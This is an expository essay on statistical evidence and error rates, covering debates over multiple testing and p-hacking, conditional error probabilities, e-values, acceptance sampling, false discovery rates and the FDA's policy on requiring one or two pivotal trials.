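Mayo and Cox don't adjust for every choice that depends on the data. When an agricultural trial tests several treatments, the p-values need no adjustment as long as the investigators report all of them, because each concerns a separate question. If an investigator switches to logarithms because her data then lie closer to a straight line, her p-value becomes more trustworthy. But if she switches because logarithms give a smaller p-value, she is like the Texas marksman who gets a high score without skill by shooting first and then drawing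 a target around the holes.

They also see no need to adjust when police search a DNA database for the source of a sample from a crime scene. Somebody certainly left the DNA, whereas the investigator with twenty tests may be explaining an effect that doesn't exist. Each person who doesn't match is almost certainly innocent, which slightly strengthens the case against the person who matches.

This is right if false matches are rare enough. With a false-match probability of one in a million, a search through 10,000 innocent people has a 1% chance of producing a match. But a search through a million innocent people has a 63% chance, almost the same as for the jelly beans. If the culprit might not be in the database, the number of people searched matters for the same reason as the number of colours tested.

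### Local evidence and global errors

Lew (2019), in *A reckless guide to P-values*, gives a different answer. He calls evidence "local" because it lies in the data about the hypothesis of interest, and error rates "global" because they belong to the procedure. Testing mauve and beige jelly beans can't change the data about green ones, so he thinks it can't change the evidence either. He also points out that the comic's pattern is what one would expect if the green colouring caused acne.

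Lew accepts that the search raises the risk of a false positive. He imagines that the p-value for green was 0.003. The common Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, giving a threshold of 0.0025, so green would narrowly fail. Lew sees no contradiction between this result and fairly encouraging evidence, because the p-value of 0.003 counts against the hypothesis that green beans are harmless, while the corrected test concerns the hypothesis that all twenty colours are. He thinks that statistics offers no formula for weighing local evidence against global errors, and that scientists must use judgement.

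Lew treats added data in the same way. A pharmacologist with five observations in each of two groups gets a p-value of 0.07, adds five more to each group, and gets 0.002. In Lew's simulations, a researcher who extends an experiment whenever the first p-value is between 0.05 and 0.1 has a false rejection rate of about 6% instead of 5%. But the final data are the same as if the pharmacologist had planned on ten observations per group from the start, and Lew holds that the evidence is the same too.

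This view depends on an account of p-values in Lew's *To P or not to P* (2013). Lew simulated a million comparisons of two groups of ten and recorded which true effects tended to produce each p-value. The results give a likelihood function for each p-value, and for Lew, a p-value conveys evidence by identifying that function. A p-value of 0.01, for instance, supports an effect of 1.5 standard deviations about 17 times as strongly as no effect. Error statisticians won't accept this account, because a likelihood function leaves out how the investigator came to report the result.

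A calculation suggests that each side is right about a different claim. Suppose that at most one colour causes acne and that each of the twenty is equally likely to be the one. A test detects a harmful colour 80% of the time and gives a false alarm for a harmless one 5% of the time. Green is significant and the other colours aren't. That outcome is 16 times as probable if green causes acne as if no colour does (0.80/0.05). If some other colour causes acne, its test must have missed it, and the ratio is only 0.20/0.95, or 0.21. The average ratio over all twenty colours is

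$$\frac{16 + 19 \times 0.21}{20} = 1.$$

The results therefore support the claim that green jelly beans cause acne, as Lew says. But they give no support to the claim that some colour does, because testing twenty harmless colours produces one significant result on average. If the scientists began with a 5% probability that one of the colours causes acne, that probability is still 5% afterwards, but the probability that green does has risen from 0.25% to 4%. Royall's example of trick packs of cards has the same structure.

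A reader who hears only about the green result may wrongly assume that the scientists had a special reason to suspect green, and so start from a much higher probability than 0.25%. She may also take the result as support for the claim that jelly beans in general cause acne. Lew himself says that the scientists must report all twenty tests.

### Which error rate belongs to the reported result?

Researchers who run several tests and report only the ones they like are **p-hacking**. Most statisticians say that this inflates the type I error rate. Mark Rubin argues in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* that it does on Mayo's account of testing, but not on another account, which he calls "formal inference".

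On Rubin's account, the relevant error rate depends on the inference the researcher reports. If she reports that at least one of the twenty colours is linked to acne, she had twenty chances to be wrong, and her error rate is 64%. If she reports a link for green, she had only one chance to be wrong, and her error rate is 5% however many other colours she tested. Rubin says that applying the 64% to green is a fallacy of division, which attributes to one member of a group something true only of the whole group. He compares the case to testing twenty athletes for drugs, where picking out the athlete who tested positive doesn't make that athlete's test any less accurate.

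In another of Rubin's examples, a researcher compares two groups and gets a p-value of 0.061. She removes an outlier, gets 0.032, and reports only the second test. The usual formula for two tests gives an error rate of 9.8%. Rubin replies that the two analyses test different statistical hypotheses, so the larger rate isn't an inflated version of the smaller one. (The 9.8% is in any case an upper limit that assumes independent tests. These two share all but one of their observations, so the true figure must be much closer to 5%.)

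Rubin is correct that a test of green beans will give a false alarm 5% of the time if green beans are harmless. But that is the error rate for someone who chose green beforehand, and the scientists in the comic would have reported whichever colour was significant. If all the colours are harmless, 64% of such studies will lead to a false report, and each report will carry an error rate of 5%. Likewise, if all twenty athletes are clean and the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, officials who test them all have a 64% chance of accusing at least one. An accused athlete would be right to ask how many others the officials had tested.

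The statistician Jelle Goeman objected that corrections such as Bonferroni's do control errors about individual hypotheses. With a threshold of 0.0025 for each colour, the chance of wrongly calling one or more harmless colours harmful is at most 5%, whichever colours are harmless. Rubin answered that Goeman confuses interchangeable parts of one large hypothesis with distinct hypotheses that have their own error rates. Goeman is right about the mathematics, since the guarantee covers every such error. But a researcher who planned twenty separate questions and reports all the answers may not need that guarantee.

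Rubin's argument is stronger when nobody can say how large the search was. A researcher who keeps trying analyses until one works might have needed two attempts with this sample and thirty with another, so there is no definite number of attempts to put into the formula. Mayo and Cox acknowledge that a highly significant but totally unexpected result is very hard to interpret when nobody can specify what the investigator was choosing from, and they recommend an independent replication where possible. Rubin would keep the nominal 5% and treat it as a hypothetical figure that is correct if the assumptions of the reported test hold.

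That protects the error rate from p-hacking but makes it much less useful to readers. Rubin says that even the Texas marksman can validly calculate the probability of hitting his painted target by chance, and that the fraud undermines only the "substantive" conclusion that he is a good shot. Rubin also concedes that hiding nineteen null results can bias the conclusion that jelly beans cause acne, if those results are evidence of no effect and bear on the claim. He would rely on critical discussion among scientists to catch this, such as a reviewer asking why the researchers tested only green jelly beans. But readers mostly want the substantive conclusion, and they can't judge it from an error rate that stays at 5% whatever the researchers did.

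Lew recommends a new experiment on green beans alone, which would avoid most of this dispute. The scientists would have chosen the hypothesis before collecting the data, so the ordinary 5% error rate would apply to their procedure on both Mayo's account and Rubin's. Under the assumptions above, a second significant result would raise the probability that green beans cause acne from 4% to 40%.

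## Evidence measures that keep a long-run guarantee

Lew thinks statistics offers no formula for weighing the evidence in one set of data against the error rates of a procedure. Other statisticians have looked for a single number that accounts for both. It would vary with the data, as a likelihood ratio does, and still have a long-run guarantee when used repeatedly.

### Error rates among equally strong results

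In the 1970s the statistician Jack Kiefer proposed sorting the results of a test by how strong they are as evidence, whichever hypothesis they favour. The investigator then reports the test's error rate among results as strong as her own, so a borderline result gets a high error rate and an extreme one a low rate. According to Berger (*Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?*, 2003), Kiefer and others noticed that a frequentist may sort results by any feature of the data, not only by an ancillary statistic. This helps the lamp manufacturer, whose count of defectives has no ancillary feature. But the usual frequentist criteria didn't show which results to group together. Berger, Brown and Wolpert (*A Unified Conditional Frequentist and Bayesian Test*, 1994) found a grouping that makes the error rates equal Bayesian posterior probabilities.

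Suppose the manufacturer samples 1,000 good batches and 1,000 bad ones. About 226 of the bad batches and 60 of the good ones will give exactly three defective lamps. The method matches high counts from bad batches with low counts from good ones, working inwards from the extremes. The 226 bad batches with three defectives are matched with 226 good batches, of which 124 have no defectives in the sample and 102 have one. Among the good batches in this group, he wrongly withholds the 60 with three defectives and rightly markets the other 226, so his type I error rate within the group is 60/286, or 0.21.

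Let $B$ be the likelihood ratio for the tested hypothesis, which is 60/226 here. The same matching gives a **conditional error probability** of

$$\frac{B}{1+B} \text{ after a rejection,} \qquad \frac{1}{1+B} \text{ after an acceptance.}$$

The first formula gives 0.002 for eight defectives. The matched outcomes meet where α and β are equal, which for the lamps is almost exactly between one and two defectives. The test therefore calls for withholding a batch even when the sample has only two defectives, but the conditional error probability is then 0.41.

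If the manufacturer keeps his cutoff at three, the rejected samples match all the samples with no defectives but only about a quarter of those with one, so some results are left unmatched. Wolpert, in *Testing Simple Hypotheses*, recommends deferring judgement on these. The manufacturer would then reach no decision on about 46% of good batches and 41% of bad ones. Berger regards this mostly as a matter of presentation, since an error probability of 0.41 already warns readers that the conclusion is very uncertain, but the manufacturer still has to decide what to do with the lamps.

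Counts also rarely match exactly. In the version that withholds at two, he has to match 729 bad batches with 736 good ones, so he would defer judgement on about 2% of the samples with one defective, chosen at random. Dass extended the method to discrete data like these in *Unified Bayesian and conditional frequentist testing procedures*, and Berger reports that the method needs much less randomisation than ordinary tests.

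Since the formula uses only the likelihood ratio, the investigator doesn't need to know the stopping rule. Suppose twenty measurements with a standard deviation of 1 have a mean of 0.7, and the true mean is either 0 or 1. Then $B$ is $e^{-4}$ and the conditional error probability of rejecting 0 is 0.018, however the investigator decided to stop.

$B/(1+B)$ is also the posterior probability of the tested hypothesis if both hypotheses started with a probability of one half. Berger sees this as an advantage for teaching, because students who mistake an error rate for the probability that the hypothesis is true would then be right. But they would be right only if the two hypotheses started out equally probable, which is not the case in most factories. If one batch in twenty is bad, about 83% of the batches with three defectives are good, although the conditional error probability is 0.21.

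The frequency guarantee also gives no reason to group results in this way rather than another. Kiefer suggested a grouping that, in one of Berger's examples, gives an error rate close to zero when the likelihood ratio is only 2 to 1. That error rate is correct for its group, but Berger rejects it because hardly anyone would treat odds of 2 to 1 as near certainty. He recommends the 1994 grouping partly because its results always agree with the Bayesian ones. In effect, he already trusts the likelihood ratio as a measure of the strength of evidence and chooses the grouping to fit it.

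### Betting against a hypothesis

An **e-value** is a non-negative number, calculated from the data by a formula chosen in advance, whose average is at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true. *E-values as statistical evidence*, by Ben Chugg, Aaditya Ramdas and Peter Grünwald, explains it as the payoff from a one-dollar bet. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor can't expect to make money, so a large payoff is evidence against it.

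The likelihood ratio for a bad batch over a good one is such a bet. It pays $0.20 if the sample contains no defective lamps, about $3.80 if it contains three, and $509 if it contains eight. Its average payoff for a good batch is

$$\sum_k P(k \mid H_1)\,\frac{P(k \mid H_2)}{P(k \mid H_1)} = \sum_k P(k \mid H_2) = 1.$$

The same cancellation works for any likelihood ratio against a hypothesis that fixes all the probabilities. The average also limits how often the bet pays a lot. If more than 5% of good batches paid $20 or more, those payments alone would bring the average above $1. In general, when the hypothesis is true, the chance that an e-value reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$.

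The manufacturer can also reinvest his winnings. If the first sample pays $3.80 and he stakes it all on a second sample from the same batch, another three defectives would bring him to about $14. A running total like this is an **e-process**, which means that if the batch is good, its average is at most 1 whenever he decides to stop. The chance that it *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most α. A likelihood ratio with a fixed alternative has the same protection under repeated looks. A sequence of separate e-values, each calculated from a larger sample than the last, doesn't always have it, because someone could stop at the highest one.

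Multiplying e-values is most useful when one study leads to another. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald imagine researchers who run a trial with 50 patients and tell their boss only that the result is "promising but not conclusive". The boss offers to pay for 30 more patients, then learns that the p-value is 0.1 and withdraws the offer. The data and sample size haven't changed, but the p-value is no longer strictly valid, because the trial would have continued if the first results had been different. Researchers can still multiply the e-values from whatever studies take place, without knowing what the boss would have done.

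E-values also work for hypotheses that cover many distributions. The bettor then bets against every distribution at once and reports the smallest total. He doesn't need an alternative hypothesis he finds plausible. If a compression program such as zip shortens a string of supposedly random bits by 10 bits, this corresponds to an e-value of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, against the hypothesis that they came from fair coin tosses. This is strong evidence that the bits aren't random, but it isn't evidence that zip describes how they arose.

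### Levels chosen after seeing the data

The lamp manufacturer who found eight defectives couldn't claim to have withheld the batch "at level 0.0000038", because he hadn't chosen that level in advance. Goodman called reporting levels chosen after the fact the problem of "roving alphas". Suppose a researcher always reports the strictest of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 that her p-value meets. If the hypothesis is true, she will report rejecting it at 0.05 in 4% of her studies, at 0.01 in 0.9%, and at 0.001 in 0.1%.

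To measure how much these claims understate her errors, one can count each false rejection as 1 divided by the claimed level. A false rejection at 0.05 then counts as 20, and one at 0.001 counts as 1,000. Someone who always uses 0.05 has an average count of 0.05 × 20 = 1. The researcher with three levels has an average of

$$0.04 \times 20 + 0.009 \times 100 + 0.001 \times 1000 = 0.8 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.7.$$

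Every further level that is ten times stricter adds another 0.9, so the average has no upper limit.

With an e-value, an analyst rejects at level α only if the e-value is at least $1/\alpha$. If each false rejection at level α counts as $1/\alpha$, the count never exceeds the e-value. The e-value averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so the count does too. This holds however the level is chosen, even if an opponent picks it after seeing the data.

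Grünwald uses the same reasoning for decisions whose stakes change. Suppose health officials will accept an average loss of one unit if a vaccine doesn't work. With a useless vaccine, they would lose 20 units by vaccinating everyone over 60, 100 by vaccinating everyone over 40, and 500 by vaccinating the whole population. If they choose the largest programme for which the p-value times the loss is at most 1, their average loss with a useless vaccine is 2.6 units. If they use 1 divided by the e-value instead of the p-value, the average is at most 1. An e-value of 509 would let them vaccinate everyone, but an e-value of 3.8 would be too low even for vaccinating only people over 60.

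E-values are also the only way to get this guarantee. In *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023), Nick Koning defined a p-value that remains valid when the user chooses the level after seeing the data. He proved that the reciprocal of this p-value must average at most 1, which makes the reciprocal an e-value. Unlike an ordinary p-value, a post-hoc p-value can be greater than 1. For example, a sample with no defective lamps has a post-hoc p-value of 5.

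| Defectives in 25 | p-value | Conditional error probability | 1 divided by the e-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.076 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| 5 | 0.0028 | 0.036 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 0.0000038 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

The last two columns are close because one is $B/(1+B)$ and the other is $B$. In *The E-Posterior*, Grünwald (2023) shows that conditional error probabilities also correspond to e-values, though of an unusual kind. For the lamps, the bet would pay nothing if the sample has fewer than two defectives, and 1 plus the likelihood ratio otherwise. Its average for a good batch is α plus the power, 0.264 + 0.729, which is just under 1. The slightly lower numbers in the table are valid only for the decision rule that withholds a batch when the sample has two or more defectives. A bettor who reinvested would also lose everything on the first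 sample with fewer than two.

### Twenty-one criteria for a measure of evidence

Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald collected 21 criteria from Bayesians, likelihoodists and defenders of error rates, and checked several measures against them. The counts below come from their table and include only criteria that a measure fully meets.

| Measure | Criteria fully met | Examples of criteria it fails |
|---|---|---|
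| p-value | 8 | the same meaning at every sample size; flexible stopping |
| Likelihood ratio, two fully specified hypotheses | 16 | hypotheses that cover a range; evidence against a single hypothesis |
| Bayes factor with a personal prior | 14 | long-run error rates; independence from the analyst |
| Every e-value | 12 | growing without limit against a false hypothesis; flexible stopping |

A Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio with each hypothesis's probabilities averaged over a prior. The last row lists only the properties that all e-values share, and many have other useful ones. For example, an e-process allows flexible stopping, and most e-values used in practice grow if the hypothesis is false. But a bet that always pays back exactly one dollar is also an e-value, and it never provides any evidence.

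Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald warn against ranking measures by the number of criteria they meet, because the criteria don't all matter equally. They still conclude that e-values meet the most criteria among measures that can handle hypotheses covering a range. By a plain count, the Bayes factor meets more, 14 to 12. Their conclusion holds if a measure gets credit for the six criteria about stopping, continuing and combining studies only when it also controls error rates, which lowers the Bayes factor's count to 8. Bayesians and frequentists already disagree about whether to require this, so the comparison is unlikely to settle much between them. The case against the p-value as a measure of evidence is stronger, because the p-value fails many criteria that its Bayesian and frequentist critics share.

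They also concede that a small e-value needn't support the tested hypothesis, since the bettor may have bet badly. It is also unclear how far e-processes can ignore outcomes that could have occurred but didn't. In an example of Pratt's, an engineer measures voltages with a meter that can't read above 10. All her readings are below 10, but a statistician who uses p-values has to redo his analysis when he learns of the limit. The limit doesn't change a likelihood ratio between two fully specified hypotheses. For more complicated hypotheses, nobody yet knows whether e-processes can be defined so that the limit doesn't change them either.

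### Weaker tests and a choice of bets

The manufacturer loses power if he uses the likelihood ratio as an e-value and rejects only when it reaches 20. He needs five defectives in his sample to reject and catches 9.8% of bad batches, whereas the ordinary test at the 5% level rejects at four or more and catches 23.6%. The loss is similar for measurements that follow a bell curve. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects at 1.64 standard errors, but a likelihood ratio can't reach 20 below 2.45, even if the investigator chose the best alternative in advance. Converting p-values into e-values is usually worse. One valid conversion is $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, which reaches 20 only when the p-value falls to about 0.0006.

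He could recover nearly all the lost power with a lottery. Suppose that whenever the e-value e is below 20, he withholds the batch with probability e/20, so that three defectives give a 19% chance of withholding. He then catches 23.5% of bad batches and still withholds at most 5% of good ones. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2026) prove in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* that if lotteries are allowed, any test that no other test improves on will use one at some levels. A lottery might be acceptable in a factory, but in a scientific report it is no more persuasive than the one in Neyman and Pearson's theory.

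He can also reproduce the ordinary test exactly with a bet that pays $20 for four or more defectives and nothing otherwise, but then four defectives and eight count the same again. *Bentkus-type asymptotic e-values* (2026) points out that all-or-nothing bets are the best e-values for anyone who only wants power at a fixed level, whereas those who want a measure of evidence usually maximise the average *logarithm* of the payoff. The logarithm suits someone who reinvests, because it makes losing everything infinitely bad. The likelihood ratio is the best bet on this criterion. If the batch is bad, this bet typically multiplies the manufacturer's money by about 2.3 with each sample of 25, so he needs about four samples to pass $20. E-values therefore don't remove the conflict between the two readings, since the user still has to choose between a bet designed for decisions and one designed for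 evidence.

Even with the logarithm, the result depends on the alternative. If the manufacturer had bet on 20% defectives instead of 10%, he would have received about $2.30 instead of $3.80 for three defectives, and $17,600 instead of $509 for eight. For two defectives he would have received $0.38 instead of $1.42, which would have counted slightly in favour of the batch instead of slightly against it. Either bet is valid if he chose it before seeing the sample. He can also split his dollar between the two, because an average of e-values is an e-value. The p-value is the same for both alternatives. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald reply that p-values and Bayes factors often depend on the analyst's choices too, but they grant that statisticians agree more on power as the standard for a good test than on any standard for a good e-value.

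A report that gives only "e = 17,600" is hard to interpret, because readers also need to know which bet the investigator made and when.

### An average over many uses

The guarantee for a level chosen after seeing the data is weaker than it sounds. If a researcher names a level only when she rejects, then every time she names one for a true hypothesis she has made an error, so her claims at 0.01 can't be wrong in just 1% of those cases. The guarantee instead limits the expected total of her false rejections, with each weighted by one divided by its level. If she tests 1,000 true hypotheses, she can expect at most about 50 false rejections if she makes them all at 0.05, 10 at 0.01, one at 0.001, or a mixture with the same weighted total. Chugg, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* that users who pick a confidence level after seeing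 the data shouldn't expect the stated share of their intervals to contain the true value.

Earlier arguments for controlling this average were only heuristic. In *Axioms for validity*, Koning (2026) proves that it is the only standard that meets three conditions. The standard must depend only on how often each decision occurs, and it must agree with the usual error rate when the level is fixed. Under it, a procedure picked at random without looking at the data must also be valid if all the available procedures are valid, and invalid if all of them are invalid.

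P-values fail the last condition. In Koning's example, when the hypothesis is true, one faulty p-value is at most 0.01 in 2% of cases and another is at most 0.05 in 8% of cases. But if a coin toss decides which of them to report, the reported number is a valid p-value. Mixing two faulty e-values can't produce a valid one, because if both average more than 1, so does any mixture of them.

However, an e-value can be valid overall but invalid for the experiment that was actually performed, because overcautious values in another possible experiment bring down the average. In Cox's example of the two balances, suppose a bet pays $20 whenever the most powerful overall test rejects. If the object has the nominal weight, the bet pays $2 on average when the coin selects the imprecise balance and practically nothing when it selects the precise one. The overall average is $1, so the bet is a valid e-value,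 but a chemist who knows that she used the imprecise balance has no reason to trust it. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because it averages 1 on each balance separately. Here too, the choice of bet matters more than the guarantee.

The guarantee holds even if the number has nothing to do with the hypothesis. A twenty-sided die that pays $20 on one face and nothing on the others gives a valid e-value against any hypothesis, but it is useless for the same reason as Neyman's roulette wheel.

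Grünwald calls his approach "quasi-conditional" because the reported result depends on the observed data, but its guarantee is an average over data that might have occurred. He considers working out what this new kind of validity means to be the main open problem. The betting interpretation does give a single e-value a meaning that α lacks. A payoff of $509 shows that the bettor did well on this sample, and we can see that without imagining further batches. But to conclude that the batch is probably bad, the manufacturer still has to judge whether 10% defectives was a sensible alternative and how common bad batches are.

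## Decisions made repeatedly under one rule

The lamp manufacturer can learn from his records how common bad batches are, and from his accounts what each kind of mistake costs him. He also actually repeats his test, on one batch after another. Fisher complained that Neyman and Wald had modelled science on this sort of work, but he did not object to using acceptance procedures in factories.

### Sampling a series of lots

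Buyers of mass-produced goods often inspect a sample to decide whether to accept a delivery, called a lot. The **producer's risk** is the probability that the buyer refuses a good lot, and the **consumer's risk** is the probability that the buyer accepts a bad one. If lots with 4% defectives count as good and lots with 10% count as bad, the lamp rule has a producer's risk of 7.6% and a consumer's risk of 53.7%.

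The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a standard for such inspections, the third edition of which appeared in January 2026. The user first chooses an acceptance quality limit, the worst average share of defectives they will tolerate over a series of lots. Tables then give the sample size and the number of defectives at which to refuse a lot. The previous edition (ISO, 1999) also tabulated each plan's producer's risk and its "consumer's risk quality", the share of defectives at which a lot still has a small stated chance of acceptance. Under the lamp rule, a lot with about 20% defectives has a 10% chance of acceptance.

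The stated purpose of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) is to use the "economic and psychological pressure" of refused lots to make producers keep their average quality up, while limiting the consumer's risk of accepting an occasional poor lot. A refusal is therefore partly a penalty, and it can work as one even if the buyer is sometimes wrong about individual lots, as long as producers know the rule and poor quality leads to more refusals.

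ISO intended the schemes in the 1999 edition mainly for a continuing series of lots, long enough for the user to switch to tighter inspection when quality drops and to lighter inspection when it stays high. Switching makes up for some of the weakness of a single small sample. Suppose a buyer tightens inspection whenever at least two of five successive lots fail the lamp test. If all five have 4% defectives, he will do so about 5% of the time, but if all five have 10%, about 76% of the time. For a single isolated lot, ISO strongly advised consulting the plan's operating characteristic curve, which shows how likely the plan is to accept a lot of each quality. This curve is essentially what Neyman called a performance characteristic.

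### The cheapest rule for the lamps

Suppose now that 10% of the manufacturer's batches are bad, that withholding a good batch costs him 1 unit, and that marketing a bad one costs him 10. His average cost per batch is

$$0.9 \times 1 \times \alpha + 0.1 \times 10 \times \beta = 0.9\alpha + \beta.$$

| Withhold the batch at | α | β | Average cost per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more defectives | 0.640 | 0.072 | 0.65 |
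| 2 or more | 0.264 | 0.271 | 0.51 |
| 3 or more | 0.076 | 0.537 | 0.61 |
| 4 or more | 0.017 | 0.764 | 0.78 |

Without any testing, he would pay 0.90 per batch by withholding everything and 1.00 by marketing everything. The cheapest rule is to withhold any batch whose sample has two or more defectives. Its α of 0.264 would seem far too high in a scientific journal, but keeping α below 5% would raise his costs by about 50%, even with the cheapest cutoff that does so, four defectives.

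He can find the same rule without calculating any error rates. Each possible sample $x$ adds $0.9\,P(x \mid H_1)$ to his average cost if he withholds the batches that produce it, and $P(x \mid H_2)$ if he markets them. He gets the lowest total by choosing the smaller amount for every sample separately, so he should withhold whenever

$$\frac{P(x \mid H_2)}{P(x \mid H_1)} > \frac{g_1 L_1}{g_2 L_2} = \frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.1 \times 10} = 0.9,$$

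where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the shares of good and bad batches and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the costs of the two errors. The likelihood ratio is 0.53 for one defective and 1.4 for two, so the cutoff falls between them.

The rule that performs best in the long run therefore judges each sample by its own likelihood ratio, taking into account the base rate and the costs. Anyone who knows both does not have to choose between performing well over many batches and attending to the current one.

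The manufacturer's action still isn't a statement about the batch. With two defectives, he withholds the batch even though the probability that it is good is about 86%, because marketing it would cost him 1.36 units on average, compared with 0.86 for withholding it.

The best cutoff also depends on the base rate. If only 5% of batches are bad, he should withhold a batch only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 1.9, and his original rule of withholding at three defectives is the cheapest. If half are bad, the cutoff is 0.1, and he should withhold every batch, since even a sample with no defectives has a ratio of 0.20. Moderate mistakes about the base rate don't cost much, though. If he withholds at two defectives when only 5% of batches are bad, he pays 0.39 per batch instead of 0.34.

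### The share of findings that are wrong

A laboratory that screens chemical compounds also uses one rule many times and bears the consequences of its own mistakes. Suppose it tests 1,000 compounds, of which 100 have a real effect, with an α of 0.05 and a power of 0.8. It will find about 80 of the real effects and get false positives from about 45 of the 900 inactive compounds. About 36% of its 125 findings will therefore be false, rather than the 5% someone would expect if they mistook α for the share of findings that are false.

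The share of significant findings that are false depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) shows that this share is below half if the odds of a real effect before testing are greater than α divided by the power. The laboratory meets this condition, since its odds are 1/9 and its α divided by the power is 1/16. A stylised case in *The Certainty Bound* (2026), based on laboratory research into Alzheimer's disease, does not. If 5% of the proposed drug targets are correct, α is 0.05 and the power is 0.5, only 34% of significant findings are true. Even perfect power would raise this only to 51%.

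In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed directly controlling the **false discovery rate**, the average share of a procedure's rejections that are false, counting the share as zero when it rejects nothing. To keep the rate below 10% with 1,000 independent tests, the laboratory sorts its p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0001, the second with 0.0002, and so on. It finds the last p-value that is below its limit and rejects every hypothesis with that p-value or a smaller one. If the real effects are all the same size and the measurements follow a bell curve, the laboratory will typically end up with a cutoff of about 0.0056 and report about 51 real effects and 5 false ones. With a Bonferroni correction, which guards against even one false finding, it would report only about 10 of the real effects.

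If the laboratory spends the same amount following up each finding, the false discovery rate is the share of that budget it will waste, which is a good reason to control the rate. But the rate is an average over the whole list of findings, and those with larger p-values are more likely to be false. With a cutoff of 0.0056, about 28% of findings just under the cutoff are false, while almost all of those with the smallest p-values are real. With the ordinary cutoff of 0.05, 36% of all findings are false, but about 79% of those just under the cutoff are.

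A high rate isn't always a fault, either. About 77% of the batches that the lamp manufacturer withholds under his cheapest rule are good. He would lose money by reducing that percentage, because wrongly withholding a batch costs him little.

### One drug trial or two

A drug regulator also decides many cases under one rule, but it doesn't bear the costs itself. Patients suffer if it approves a useless drug or turns away a useful one, and companies pay for the trials. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which it long understood to mean at least two convincing trials. The usual standard for each trial is a one-sided p-value of at most 0.025. An ineffective drug has a 1 in 40 chance of meeting this once, and a chance of

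$$0.025^2 = 0.000625,$$

or 1 in 1,600, of meeting it in two independent trials. (This assumes that the company runs exactly two. If it runs three and needs any two to succeed, the chance is about 1 in 540.)

Since 1997 the law has also allowed the FDA to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, such as results for a related disease. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, cites earlier work in which the share of approvals with two pivotal trials (trials that a company relies on to show that its drug works) fell from about 81% in the mid-1990s to about 53% by 2015–2017. In February 2026, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the FDA would normally ask for one trial with confirmatory evidence. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad headed its centre for biological products.

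Prasad and Makary accept the arithmetic behind requiring two trials but think it suits a world where companies test inert substances. Companies now often know how a drug acts on a disease and can check whether it changes the relevant biological markers, so fewer useless drugs should reach a large trial. Prasad and Makary also point out that two trials give no protection if both compare the drug with an outdated treatment, and that a pivotal trial can cost $30 million to $150 million. They would still consider requesting a second trial if a drug's mechanism is vague or if the measured outcome is short-term or unstable.

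Lega, Provencher and colleagues object in *Redefining Regulatory Proof* that this statistical case doesn't fully account for prior plausibility and power. To see how much these matter, suppose 1,000 drugs reach pivotal trials and each trial has a power of 0.9.

| Share of drugs that work | Trials required | Effective drugs approved | Ineffective drugs approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
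|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | one | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7% |
| 50% | two | 405 | 0.3 | under 0.1% |
| 10% | one | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
| 10% | two | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7% |

If half of the drugs work, requiring a second trial keeps out about 12 ineffective drugs and 45 effective ones. If one in ten works, it keeps out about 22 ineffective drugs and 9 effective ones. The argument for a single trial is therefore much stronger where the biology is well understood than where most candidates fail. *From Signal to Certainty* (2026) makes a related point about chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease in which treatment effects are often modest and the main outcomes vary widely.

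The FDA could guard against chance findings without a second trial by asking for one large trial with a stricter threshold. A single trial twice the size of each of the two, with a one-sided α of 1 in 1,600, would give the same protection and have about 91% power, compared with 81% for two separate successes. But this calculation leaves out errors in a trial's design, such as using an outcome that patients report differently once they guess which treatment they are getting. A larger trial with the same flaw only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Lega and colleagues call replication a "structural safeguard" for this kind of reason, and the FDA grants that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than two identical ones, because a hidden flaw is less likely to affect both.

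### Does the FDA still require control of α?

In June 2026 the FDA set out the new policy more fully in a nonbinding draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which was open for comment until 22 September. The FDA calls limiting the type I error probability the "traditional approach" and describes testing at a one-sided 0.025 level as common. But it adds that the right level for a single trial without strong outside support depends on how probable it was before the trial that the drug works, and that 0.025 may be too lenient when this probability is low. For severe or rare diseases without good treatments, it may accept a higher level, considering the consequences of both kinds of error. The prior probability and the consequences of each error are also the quantities in the lamp manufacturer's formula, but the FDA doesn't attach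 numbers to them.

The FDA went further in another draft, FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which it issued in January. A Bayesian trial usually succeeds if

$$\Pr(d > a) > c,$$

where $d$ is the size of the drug's effect, $a$ is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and $c$ is the required posterior probability. The FDA describes three ways to choose $a$ and $c$. A company can set them so that an ineffective drug still passes no more than 2.5% of the time. If its prior accurately summarises what was known before the trial, it can instead read the posterior directly, so that a 98% probability of benefit leaves a 2% probability that the drug doesn't work. Or it can choose the criterion that minimises the expected loss from wrong decisions.

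Controlling α can defeat the purpose of using earlier data. Suppose an early trial found an effect 1.5 standard errors above zero, and a company runs a new trial four times as large. If the company starts from a flat prior, pools the two trials and requires a 97.5% posterior probability of some benefit, the new trial needs a result only 1.44 standard errors above zero. An ineffective drug would reach this about 7.5% of the time. To reduce that to 2.5%, the company would have to require 1.96 standard errors from the new trial, the same threshold it would use without the early trial.

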